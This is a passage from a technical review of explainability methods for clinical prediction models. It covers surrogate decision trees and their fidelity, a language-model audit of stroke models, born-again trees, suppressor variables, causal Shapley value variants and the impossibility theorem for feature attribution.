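| Boosted trees trained on soft scores | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Single tree trained on outcomes | 0.60 |
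| Single trees trained on soft scores | 0.67 to 0.71 |

On this task, both kinds of tree did better when trained on soft scores than on the deaths themselves. But the AUC varied by 0.06 or more between test runs, so the small lead of the best boosted trees over the best network is little evidence that they are better. On a second task, about ventilator-free days, three of the six boosted imitators did worse than boosted trees trained on outcomes.

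AUC compares a model's predictions with what happened to the children, so it does not measure a surrogate's fidelity to the original model. Two models can have the same AUC and still disagree about which children are in danger.

The boosted trees are also hard to read. There were up to 100 of them, each with up to three levels of conditions, so a doctor working out one child's score by hand might have to check 300 conditions and add up 100 numbers. Che and colleagues instead show one important tree and a ranking of the inputs. In the surrogate that predicted death best, the top four inputs, which include oxygenation and airway pressure, account for only 13.5% of the total importance, and the rest is spread across the other 105 inputs.

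The researchers acknowledge that a single tree is easier to read, but found that single trees predicted poorly. They grew those trees until every leaf was pure. With soft scores as targets, such a tree can have nearly one leaf per child, which makes it hard to read and tends to fit noise. The comparison therefore does not show how much accuracy a short, pruned tree would have lost.

### Training a network to be easy to imitate

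Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the network instead of the surrogate. During training, they penalised the network if only a long tree could imitate it:

training loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

The software calculates the path length by fitting a tree to the network's current predictions and counting the conditions between the top of the tree and each patient's leaf. Engineers train networks by following gradients, but the path length has no usable gradient, so the researchers trained a second, small network to estimate it from the first network's weights.

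A single tree for all patients may be too simple to be accurate or too long to read. Wu and colleagues gave each region of patients its own tree, using groups that doctors already recognise, such as intensive-care patients with similar organ failure scores. When they penalised the total path length across all the trees, the network became trivially simple for some groups and stayed complex for others. They got better results by concentrating the penalty on the regions with the longest trees.

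They tested the method on an intensive-care database, where the networks predicted whether patients were receiving each of four treatments, and on HIV data with 15 outcomes related to drug response. The trees agreed with the networks on 90.0% of the intensive-care examples and 89.7% of the HIV examples. Across these and four non-clinical datasets, agreement averaged 89%.

The tree disagrees with the network it is supposed to explain on about one intensive-care example in ten. Wu and colleagues consider some disagreement desirable, because a network that always agreed with its tree would add nothing to it. They expect the network to use its extra flexibility on difficult examples, which would make the tree least reliable for the patients whose predictions most need explaining.

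An intensive-care specialist who saw the trees confirmed that mental status was a key factor in predicting ventilation. An HIV specialist compared two trees for a high-risk group and preferred the distilled one to one trained directly on the data, because its splits contained more genetic information about the virus. Each of these judgements of plausibility came from a single doctor. The method also requires control over training, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished model it has bought.

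### Treatment-effect trees for heart failure

Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, built surrogate trees to help doctors choose treatments. They used four randomised trials of drugs for HFpEF, a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. For each trial, they trained a regression model to estimate how much more a patient would improve on the drug than on placebo. They then fitted a tree to these estimates, with at most three levels of splits and at least 5% of the patients in each leaf.

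| Drug | R² between tree and model | Agreement on high or low benefit | Patients per 100 whom the tree puts in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | 0.665 | 78.8% | 21 |
| Isosorbide mononitrate | 0.642 | 82.3% | 18 |
| Inorganic nitrite | 0.587 | 77.6% | 22 |
| Sildenafil | 0.540 | 80.6% | 19 |

The tree and the model would disagree about 21 of every 100 patients in the spironolactone trial. If each put half of the patients in the high-benefit group and doctors followed the tree, 10 or 11 patients in the model's low-benefit group would get the drug, and as many in its high-benefit group would not. Two random divisions into halves would agree on about 50 patients, so the useful range for measuring agreement is 50 to 100.

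The R² values mean that the trees miss between a third and almost half of the variation in predicted benefit. A tree's typical error is 58% to 68% as large as the error from giving every patient the average estimate. The trees also rank differently on the two measures, since the sildenafil tree has the lowest R² but the second-highest agreement.

Santana and colleagues fitted the trees to the same patients they had used to train the models, so agreement may be lower for new patients. A close match also doesn't make up for a weak model. The sildenafil tree matches its model about as well as the other trees match theirs, but the model did not separate patients who benefited more from those who benefited less by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.10), and the researchers say the data are insufficient to identify who benefits.

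### Surrogates written by a language model

The heart failure trees are short and match loosely. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, obtained much closer matches with much longer surrogates. They trained eight models on 25 clinical variables from the International Stroke Trial to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 32 models in total.

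OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It did not know which models had planted flaws, and it could only submit patients' data and receive predictions. In each audit, it had to write a surrogate formula and list the model's problems and any unexpected relationships. For comparison, an analyst fitted a 42-term formula to each model's predictions. The table gives the average difference in log-odds between surrogate and model.

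| Audited models | Language model's surrogate | Analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model) | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.126 | 0.186 |

For a patient whose predicted risk is 50%, an upward error of 0.126 would give about 53%, and one of 0.186 about 55%. The language model's average error for neural networks would give about 57%. The language model's surrogates had an overall R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the analyst's.

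Part of this advantage may come from the length of the language model's formulas, which had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which multiplied two inputs. Liu and Yang say that people can test such a surrogate but a clinician can't read it at a glance, and that a shorter one would match less well.

The planted flaws were of three kinds. Some models underestimated the risk of a subgroup, some treated an established risk factor as protective, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. The language model found 23 of the 24 flaws in all three runs and missed the other, the smallest reversal of a risk factor, every time. A script the researchers wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The prompt also named the three kinds, so the test does not show how well a language model finds flaws that nobody has thought of.

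The audits also produced many less useful reports. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, the language model reported at least one problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these failures were real but small jumps in risk, though the program could not find 15% of the 1,089 problems in the model. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each such report before a person reads it, since anyone can test one by running the model again.

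### How a close match can mislead

Overall fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when fidelity is poor in a small group. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. R² between the two was about 0.65 for middle incomes but 0.289 for the lowest 10%. A clinical surrogate could fail in the same way for newborns or dialysis patients if the original model was trained on few of them. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem.

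Limits on a tree's size can have a similar effect. In Santana and colleagues' spironolactone model, a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min, a sign of severe kidney impairment, has the largest coefficient, and it raises the predicted benefit. If fewer than 5% of patients have a clearance that low, the tree cannot have a separate leaf for them. The tree does split at 71.9 mL/min, but among diabetic patients on glucose-lowering tablets, it predicts strong harm for those below the split. Both patterns can exist in the model, because most patients below 71.9 may be well above 30. A doctor who read only the tree could still draw the wrong conclusion about severe kidney disease.

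Different trees can also match a model equally well. In the small model of fever and low oxygen, a tree with four leaves reproduces every output exactly, and it may split by fever first or by oxygen first. A doctor who assumes the top split is the most important factor would name fever from one tree and low oxygen from the other.

Ordinary software can produce such differences by itself. Wu and colleagues found that their tree-fitting program considered a random selection of inputs at each split, so repeated runs gave different trees. They fixed the random seed to make the program return the same tree each time, but this does not make it the only tree that fits. Herbinger and colleagues recommend measuring stability by fitting two trees to slightly different data and comparing how they group the same patients:

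Rand index = pairs of patients that both trees treat alike / all pairs

Two trees match on a pair of patients if both put the two patients in the same leaf or both put them in different leaves. Suppose one tree groups patients A and B and leaves C apart, while the other groups B and C and leaves A apart. The trees match on only one of the three pairs, A and C, so the index is 1/3.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different variables. In the sildenafil model, the stage of chronic kidney disease has the strongest influence on predicted benefit. The surrogate tree splits first on oedema (swelling from retained fluid), which is among the model's top five influences, and then on body surface area and the heart's ejection fraction, which are not. The tree still agrees with the model on 80.6% of patients. When clinical measurements are correlated, one can replace another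 with little loss of fidelity.

A close match is most misleading when the surrogate and the original use different inputs. A decision tree that splits on pixels would be unreadable, so engineers might distil a chest X-ray network into a tree that uses blood tests and a severity score. Suppose the network relies on the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the film. The tree could still match it well by using the severity score, because the sickest patients have portable X-rays. A committee would then approve a sensible-looking tree and never learn about the shortcut. Engineers could expose the problem by covering the word and running both models again, since the network's output would change while the tree's would not.

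A surrogate can also match a model closely and still predict badly. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. The next table compares the predictions with the actual costs.

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
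| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh explains that the surrogate leaves out the nonlinear part of the network, which gave the network its advantage. This accounts for the gap between the surrogate and the network, but not for the gap between the surrogate and the linear model fitted to the data. Because the surrogate and this model are both least-squares formulas fitted to the same people, they can differ only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern, such as underestimating costs more as people get older. The surrogate probably reproduced such errors, while the model fitted to the data would not have. The result comes from one network and one dataset, so it shows that high fidelity and poor prediction can occur together, but not how often they do.

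The surrogate inherits confounding from the original model in the same way. An accurate tree for a sepsis mortality model may contain a rule such as "high vasopressor dose, high risk", which doctors could easily mistake for treatment advice. The heart failure trees avoid part of this problem because the trials assigned the drugs at random. But a split on diabetes does not show that diabetes itself reduces the drug's benefit, because diabetes was not randomized.

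Original models also contain noise, and a faithful description of a model includes that noise. From the eight stroke models without planted flaws, the language model extracted 601 relationships that went beyond established risk factors. In patients who joined the trial later, 11% of these relationships held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. The test does not show whether the relationships that held are causal.

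### Compiling a forest into one tree

A surrogate can match some models exactly. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Its output changes only at the cut-off values in those trees, so a single tree that is large enough can reproduce the forest's output for every possible patient. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer developed an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020).

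A single tree that exactly reproduces a forest can be much larger than the forest. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, forests of ten small trees had an average of 61 leaves in total. The equivalent single tree had 2,279 leaves when built with the fewest levels, and 890 when built with the fewest leaves. It is larger because it has to represent all ten votes at once, so it repeats conditions from one small tree inside the branches of another. A doctor could still follow one patient through about 12 conditions in the 2,279-leaf tree, but a committee could not review the whole tree. Other datasets produced smaller trees, and one non-medical forest with 43 leaves became a tree with 20.

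Finding the smallest exact tree also takes a lot of computing time. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, and the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the breast cancer data, the algorithm took 39 seconds to find the tree with the fewest levels and 23 minutes to find the one with the fewest leaves. Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that matches the forest exactly but produces a larger tree. They consider exact surrogates for neural networks generally unattainable.

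Many of the 2,279 leaves cover combinations of values that no patient in the training data had. When the researchers pruned these leaves, the tree shrank to 36 leaves and its accuracy on new patients fell only from 95.3% to 94.6%. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the original model exactly, and a real patient with a rare combination of findings may fall into a leaf that the researchers removed. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires an exact match only for plausible patients, though someone must still define which patients are plausible.

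Even a single tree that reproduces a forest's predictions exactly may not show which factor matters most. In one example from Vidal and colleagues, such a tree started with a split that none of the trees in the forest started with.

### Training a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should train readable models from the start in such cases instead of explaining black boxes. As Vidal and Ferry summarise it, Rudin's objection to approximate surrogates is that they add another layer of opacity and another possible source of error. The heart failure trees, for example, disagree with their models on about 20 patients in 100, and a doctor who has only the tree can't tell which ones. If a short tree did match its model on every patient, the hospital could use the tree and discard the model.

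*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a rule proposed by Rudin that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. This would be very hard to prove because there are countless readable models to rule out, and the article expects that the rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that such decisions ever require a black box, and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable alternative.

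Rudin's argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, as the four heart attack models from the UK Biobank did, so a readable model may be as accurate as the others. The stroke models also support the argument. On later patients, the logistic regressions and the additive models had an AUC of 0.794, the boosted trees 0.792, and the neural networks 0.789 to 0.791. A hospital that chose the neural network would have had a model that was harder to read and imitate, with no gain in accuracy.

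Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where possible, but reply that complex models predict better in many situations and then need to be explained. They note that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. In Che and colleagues' study, the best network also predicted mortality better than logistic regression (AUC 0.77 against 0.69), though 398 children are too few to measure that gap precisely. The stroke models were equally accurate, but they used 25 variables that doctors had already defined and recorded. A network that reads X-rays has to find its own features among the pixels, so the stroke result is weak evidence about imaging. However, Rudin's paper includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes.

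Rudin's alternative also requires the data and the authority to train a new model. A hospital that can only send patients' data to a company's model and receive predictions has neither, and a surrogate may be its only way to inspect the company's model as a whole. Used this way, the surrogate helps find faults, as in the stroke audit, and doctors don't have to rely on it for individual patients.

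Vidal and Ferry describe another option, a hybrid in which a rule list handles the patients its rules cover and passes the others to a black box. If the rules cover 70 patients out of 100, those 70 get an exact explanation, because the rule they are shown is the one that produced the prediction. The other 30 get a black-box prediction, and their doctors know that it came from the black box.

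## What mathematics shows about attribution and causes

Better engineering can fix explanations that mislead because a surrogate fits badly or because SHAP values were approximated. Other explanations mislead even when the model is the best one possible and the computation is exact. Researchers have proved this with invented examples that are small enough to solve completely and whose equations specify the true causes.

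### Breakfast before a blood test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified equation, the measured glucose is:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. People with diabetes eat the same breakfasts as everyone else, so the diagram has only two arrows:

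carbohydrate → glucose ← diabetes

Glucose is a collider, because breakfast and diabetes both raise it. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor, a feature that may be unrelated to the outcome but helps a model by accounting for noise in another feature. A model can't predict diabetes from carbohydrate intake alone, but it can use it to work out how much of the glucose came from food.

Suppose the test shows a glucose of 130. After a breakfast of 20 g, the equation predicts 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. The measured value is close to 133, and Bayes' rule gives a 99% probability of diabetes. After a breakfast of 100 g, the predictions are 125 and 165, so food alone explains the result, and the probability of diabetes is 0.04%.

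If nobody asked about breakfast, the predicted glucose is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, with a standard deviation of about 14 because variation in breakfast adds to the noise. A glucose of 130 is almost halfway between the two predictions. It fits diabetes slightly better, but diabetes is less common, so the probability of diabetes is 18%.

These numbers are all that the Shapley calculation needs. For the patient who ate 100 g:

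| What is known about the patient | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 |
| Carbohydrate only | 0.150 |
| Glucose only | 0.177 |
| Both | 0.0004 |

Carbohydrate adds nothing if it comes first and −0.177 if it comes after glucose, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.09. Glucose adds 0.027 if it comes first and −0.150 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.06. The two values sum to −0.15, which is the fall from 15% to almost zero.

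A chart would therefore show a large breakfast lowering this patient's probability of diabetes. For the patient who ate 20 g, carbohydrate gets +0.41, so a small breakfast appears to raise the probability. Anyone reading the chart would know that one breakfast neither causes diabetes nor protects against it. With a less familiar variable, such as the level of some protein, a doctor might have no reason to doubt the same pattern.

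### Why a perfect model does not help

The probabilities in the table follow from the true equation, so no model could improve on them, and the Shapley values are exact. Breakfast also belongs in the model, because without it the model would give both patients a probability of 18%, although one almost certainly has diabetes and the other almost certainly does not.

The score is negative because the calculation holds glucose fixed at 130. Food and diabetes are competing explanations for that result, so among people who have it, those who ate more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes. Hospital admission created the same kind of association between pneumonia and hip fracture, but in that case the selection of patients had distorted the data. Here the data cover everyone, and the association appears when the calculation adds carbohydrate to a known glucose value. More training data would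 make the estimate of this association more precise but would not remove it.

A reader also can't tell from a negative bar what kind of variable produced it, because a drug that prevents diabetes would get a negative score too. Martin and Haufe could dismiss the breakfast effect only because they knew which variables cause which.

A suppressor can also be a real risk factor, and then its score may have the wrong sign. In a second invented example by Martin and Haufe, body mass index raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. The model also receives the patient's current glucose and average blood sugar, both of which rise with diabetes and with body mass index. The Shapley values for a high body mass index are mostly negative, because a heavy patient's weight accounts for part of a given blood sugar reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of diabetes.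 A doctor could misread these values as evidence that obesity protects against diabetes.

### Most other methods credit suppressors too

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what about a dozen methods do with a suppressor. In their problem, the first feature is the outcome plus noise, and the second is only noise. If the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weights w₁ and w₂ of the best possible model satisfy:

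w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor has a weight of zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. If the noise in the first feature is 2.5 times as large as in the second, and the correlation is 0.9, the suppressor's weight is 2.25 times that of the informative feature. Keeping only the features with the highest scores would therefore not remove the suppressor.

The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score, and SHAP does so with either method of filling in absent inputs. Counterfactual explanations also change the suppressor's value. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that acting on the suggested change could have no effect on the real outcome. In the breakfast example, a counterfactual might propose a larger breakfast to get a negative diabetes result, but eating it would not change the patient's diabetes.

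Wilming and colleagues found the same with tests that scramble or delete a feature and measure how much worse the model predicts. Researchers often use these tests to check whether an explanation is faithful. A chart with a long bar for carbohydrate would rightly pass because the model relies on carbohydrate, but passing does not show that carbohydrate is related to diabetes.

Several methods did give the suppressor exactly zero. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, meaning how far the two rise and fall together across patients. The log-odds of the breakfast model are 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7, and the variance of carbohydrate is 25² = 625. Carbohydrate's covariance with the log-odds is then:

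0.4 × (0.4 × 625) − 0.16 × 625 = 100 − 100 = 0

People who eat more have higher glucose, which raises the model's output, and the negative weight on carbohydrate exactly cancels this rise. The gradient reflects only that weight, −0.16, whereas the covariance also depends on how the features vary together in patients.

A version of Shapley values that divides up a linear model's R² instead of its prediction also gave the suppressor zero credit, but only when the software reused one model for every combination of features. When Wilming and colleagues assumed a newly trained model for each combination, the suppressor got credit.

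Their proofs cover a linear problem with two features and a suppressor that has no relation to the outcome. In simulations with more features, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME and several other methods could not reject suppressors either. It also says that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. The mathematics shows that a feature can have a long bar in an attribution chart without being linked to the disease, but it does not show how often this happens in clinical charts.

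### Scoring features one at a time

The covariance method avoids suppressors by looking at each feature separately. The simplest version of this idea measures how much one feature changes the probability when nothing else is known. In the breakfast example, it correctly gives carbohydrate a score of zero. But it gives glucose +0.03 for both patients, so the patient with a 99% probability of diabetes and the patient with a 0.04% probability get identical explanations.

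It can also miss everything that matters. Martin and Haufe use the product of two independent features:

Y = X₁ × X₂

Let each feature be +1 or −1 with equal probability. (Martin and Haufe print the example with values of 0 and 1, which give nonzero single-feature scores.) X₁ could be a donor's tissue type and X₂ the recipient's, with Y equal to +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Knowing only one person's type doesn't help predict a match, because the other person is equally likely to have either type. Each feature therefore scores zero alone, although together they determine the outcome. Shapley values handle this case well, giving each feature half the credit for a match.

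An explanation method therefore has to analyze features together to find effects like this one, but doing so from data alone can produce the spurious breakfast effect. Martin and Haufe conclude that the method also needs information about what causes what.

### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Researchers have proposed several versions of Shapley values that account for causal relationships. Most still average over orders or combinations of features but treat the other features differently.

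**Interventional Shapley values** use the marginal filling-in described earlier and need no causal diagram. The intervention changes the model's inputs, not the patient.

**Asymmetric Shapley values** keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. Carbohydrate must therefore come before glucose, and in that position it still adds nothing. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced the method, which needs only a partial order of the features. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the method can use a single known cause by placing it first and letting the other features follow in any order.

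**Causal Shapley values** set the known features by intervention and let the absent ones respond as the causal diagram describes. Setting breakfast carbohydrate to 100 g raises glucose, as it would in a real patient, while setting glucose to 130 leaves breakfast unchanged. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) requires a partial order of the features and, for any group whose order is unknown, whether a shared cause links them or they influence one another. The software package *shapr* (2025), which computes both asymmetric and causal values, requires the same information.

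**Causal-context Shapley values** are Martin and Haufe's own proposal. The method observes the feature it is scoring but sets all the others by intervention:

contribution of Xⱼ in context S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

E is an average, and do(S) is an intervention on the features in S. Setting glucose by intervention removes both arrows into it. Glucose then carries no information about diabetes, so knowing about breakfast does not help interpret the glucose reading, and carbohydrate scores zero. The method needs a diagram that includes both the features and the outcome, and it assumes that no unrecorded variable influences several of them.

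Applying each definition to the patient who ate 100 g gives the following scores. The first row is the calculation from the start of this section.

| Method | Carbohydrate | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Interventional Shapley | −0.23 | +0.08 | −0.15 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.19 | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Causal-context Shapley | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

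Interventional and causal Shapley values make the breakfast effect larger. Both combine a glucose of 130 with breakfasts from the whole population, including many small ones for which the model predicts diabetes with near certainty. The average prediction is 38%, and both methods attribute the drop from that average to the patient's large breakfast. Causal Shapley values don't avoid this, because they explain the model's output, and carbohydrate is one of the causes of that output. A related method, do-Shapley, explains the disease instead. It gives both features zero because neither causes diabetes, so its values don't show that glucose is informative.

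Only the last two rows give breakfast the attribution a doctor would expect, and each has a drawback. Causal-context values need not add up to the prediction. Here they account for only −0.06 of the −0.15 change, so a bar chart of them would leave most of the change unexplained.

Asymmetric values add up, but they depend heavily on the order of the inputs. Suppose an infection causes inflammation, and causes fever only through that inflammation. Inflammation must come first and gets all the credit, so fever scores zero, even though a doctor with only a thermometer would learn something from it. Heskes and colleagues showed another weakness using a function that returns 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If the user adds an arrow of strength zero from the first input to the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2, although neither the data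 nor the model has changed.

### Where the diagram comes from

The data often cannot supply the diagram. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that uses only one of two related features. Suppose a model's output equals the severity of a patient's sleep apnoea, and it ignores obesity. Both features have an average of zero, each extra unit of obesity goes with half a unit of apnoea, and the patient scores 2 on both. There are 2 points of credit to divide, and obesity gets:

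| True causes | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity causes apnoea | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One gene causes both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The patients' records would look the same in both rows, so someone has to specify in the software which row is true. In the first, losing weight would reduce apnoea and so lower the prediction, an effect that interventional values miss entirely. In the second, losing weight would change nothing, and only the causal and interventional values give obesity zero.

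*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn the diagram from the data instead of relying on experts. The software tests which features remain associated once others are known, draws the arrows it can, and estimates the strength of each. It then weights every feature's score by that feature's estimated total effect on the outcome. The tests can fail to determine the direction of some arrows, as they would for obesity and apnoea. The weighting also assumes that features cause the outcome. In the correct breakfast diagram, no arrow leads from carbohydrate or glucose to diabetes, so both weights would be zero and there would be no credit to divide.

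This is a serious limitation in diagnosis, where the disease usually causes the test results. Martin and Haufe designed their method for such cases, and they also tried it on real measurements of proteins in cells, for which biologists had already worked out the causal diagram. The task was to predict the level of a protein, PKA. Taken alone, a higher level of another protein, PKC, went with slightly more PKA, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or negative. Its causal-context values kept the slight positive relation. That fits the theory, because colliders connect the two proteins in the diagram, but the paper includes no experiment to check which score is right.

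Martin and Haufe's method also has to train two new models for each feature and each set of other features, so the computation grows very quickly with the number of inputs. It also needs variables that mean the same thing in every patient, but a pixel near the centre of a chest X-ray may show the heart in one patient and lung in the next. Martin and Haufe did not apply their method to images, which would first require turning pixels into stable variables, so it does not directly fix saliency maps.

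### Is the score at least correct about the model?

A defender of SHAP can reply that the breakfast score is correct. The model does lower its estimate as carbohydrate rises, and a method that explains models should report this even if breakfast affects patients differently.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this reply precise. It distinguishes a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the program. The program computes its output from those numbers, so they cause the output, regardless of what causes what in the patient. Changing one number while leaving the rest alone is therefore an experiment on the program, and interventional Shapley values average the results of such experiments. On this view, −0.23 is the right score for carbohydrate, and the zero from the causal-context method would hide the effect of the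 carbohydrate entry on the model's output.

The reply does not apply to every score labelled SHAP. Conditional filling-in can credit an input the model ignores, as it did in the surgery example. Janzing and colleagues give a case in which the ignored input gets as much credit as the one the model uses. Such a score misdescribes the program and also gives no information about causes.

In *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, Liu and Ungar (2021) accept that interventional values describe the model but doubt that doctors can use them. Their example is a model that predicts death from systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the higher and lower readings of each heartbeat. The interventional value for one reading holds the other fixed, but drugs that lower blood pressure usually change both.

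Liu and Ungar suggest grouping related measurements. In a model of survival trained on a US health survey, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and the difference between them each ranked below a poverty index in importance. When Liu and Ungar combined the three into one input and retrained the model, blood pressure ranked third, behind only age and gender. Grouping brings the score closer to something a doctor can act on, but the score still describes the effect of blood pressure on the model's prediction. Liu and Ungar call such scores causal, and a reader could easily think they measure the effect of treatment on survival.

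The meaning of a Shapley value depends on the quantity it divides among the features. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, show that ordinary SHAP cannot identify the confounders. If a patient characteristic affects survival equally with and without a drug, it cancels out of the drug's estimated benefit, so a SHAP chart of that benefit may omit it even when it is the main reason treated patients do worse in hospital records. Their method instead divides the bias, which is the gap between the raw difference in outcomes and the difference after adjusting for every recorded characteristic. This works only if the records include all the confounders.

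The defence is therefore reasonable for interventional values when it is read as a claim about an average over many altered inputs. But doctors usually want to know something more specific about the model, such as whether its estimate would rise if one of this patient's input values rose. A proof about that question gives a much less favourable answer.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in the journal *PNAS*, ask what a user can infer from a feature's score about how the model responds to changes in that feature near the patient's value. Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

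- It is complete, as integrated gradients are: the scores add up to the gap between the patient's prediction and the reference's average.
- It is linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also has two conditions. The first is that the feature can vary around the patient's value and the reference includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image or a set of other patients usually does. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

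Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, and bases the decision only on the scores. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first kind of model, and specificity is the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Under these conditions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and reaches this limit, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

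A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the input is C-reactive protein, the patient's value is 100, and the reference value is 5. Model A's predicted risk rises in a straight line from 10% at 5 to 40% at 100, and keeps rising. Model B's also starts at 10%, but climbs to 60% at a value of 60, then falls, passing 40% at 100. Because the method is complete, it must give C-reactive protein a score of +0.30 in both models. Yet if the patient's value rose slightly, model A would return a higher risk and model B a lower one. The score depends only on the predicted risks at the reference value and the patient's value, so it can't show whether a small increase from the patient's value would raise or lower the risk.

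The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. It rules out two common readings of a chart:

- A positive score does not imply that a higher value would raise the prediction.
- A score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

The second matters for anyone checking for shortcuts, because the network may respond strongly to the pixels of the word "PORTABLE" even if their scores are near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

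The guarantee is for the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that models like B are not rare. First, they prove that the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models in a simple family of curves with one input. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and checked the scores against what the networks did when each feature changed slightly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

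None of the eight datasets involved clinical prediction, and for images the researchers tested single pixels. Doctors look at whole regions of a heat map, which may be more informative than one pixel. The results are still strong evidence against assuming that real networks are simple enough for the scores to work.

The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution. If the model is linear, all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover its behaviour. The plain gradient is also reliable for small enough changes to the input, because it measures the slope directly. Integrated gradients lack this guarantee because they also depend on how the model behaves on inputs far from the patient's.

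### Asking the model directly

A user can find out how a model responds to a change in an input by making the change and running the model again. For models A and B, entering a C-reactive protein of 101 instead of 100 would show which way the predicted risk moves.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a check needs. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ ever moves the output by at least ε, and the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature. The user tries n random values in that range and reports a dependence if the output moves. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that the model ignores there, and the probability of detecting a real dependence is at least:

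1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each run has at least a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, so five runs detect it at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence on ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time. That is feasible for a fast model, but the same brute-force search over every pixel of an X-ray is not. Covering a word the user already suspects, such as "PORTABLE", takes only two runs, but it tests only that one change.

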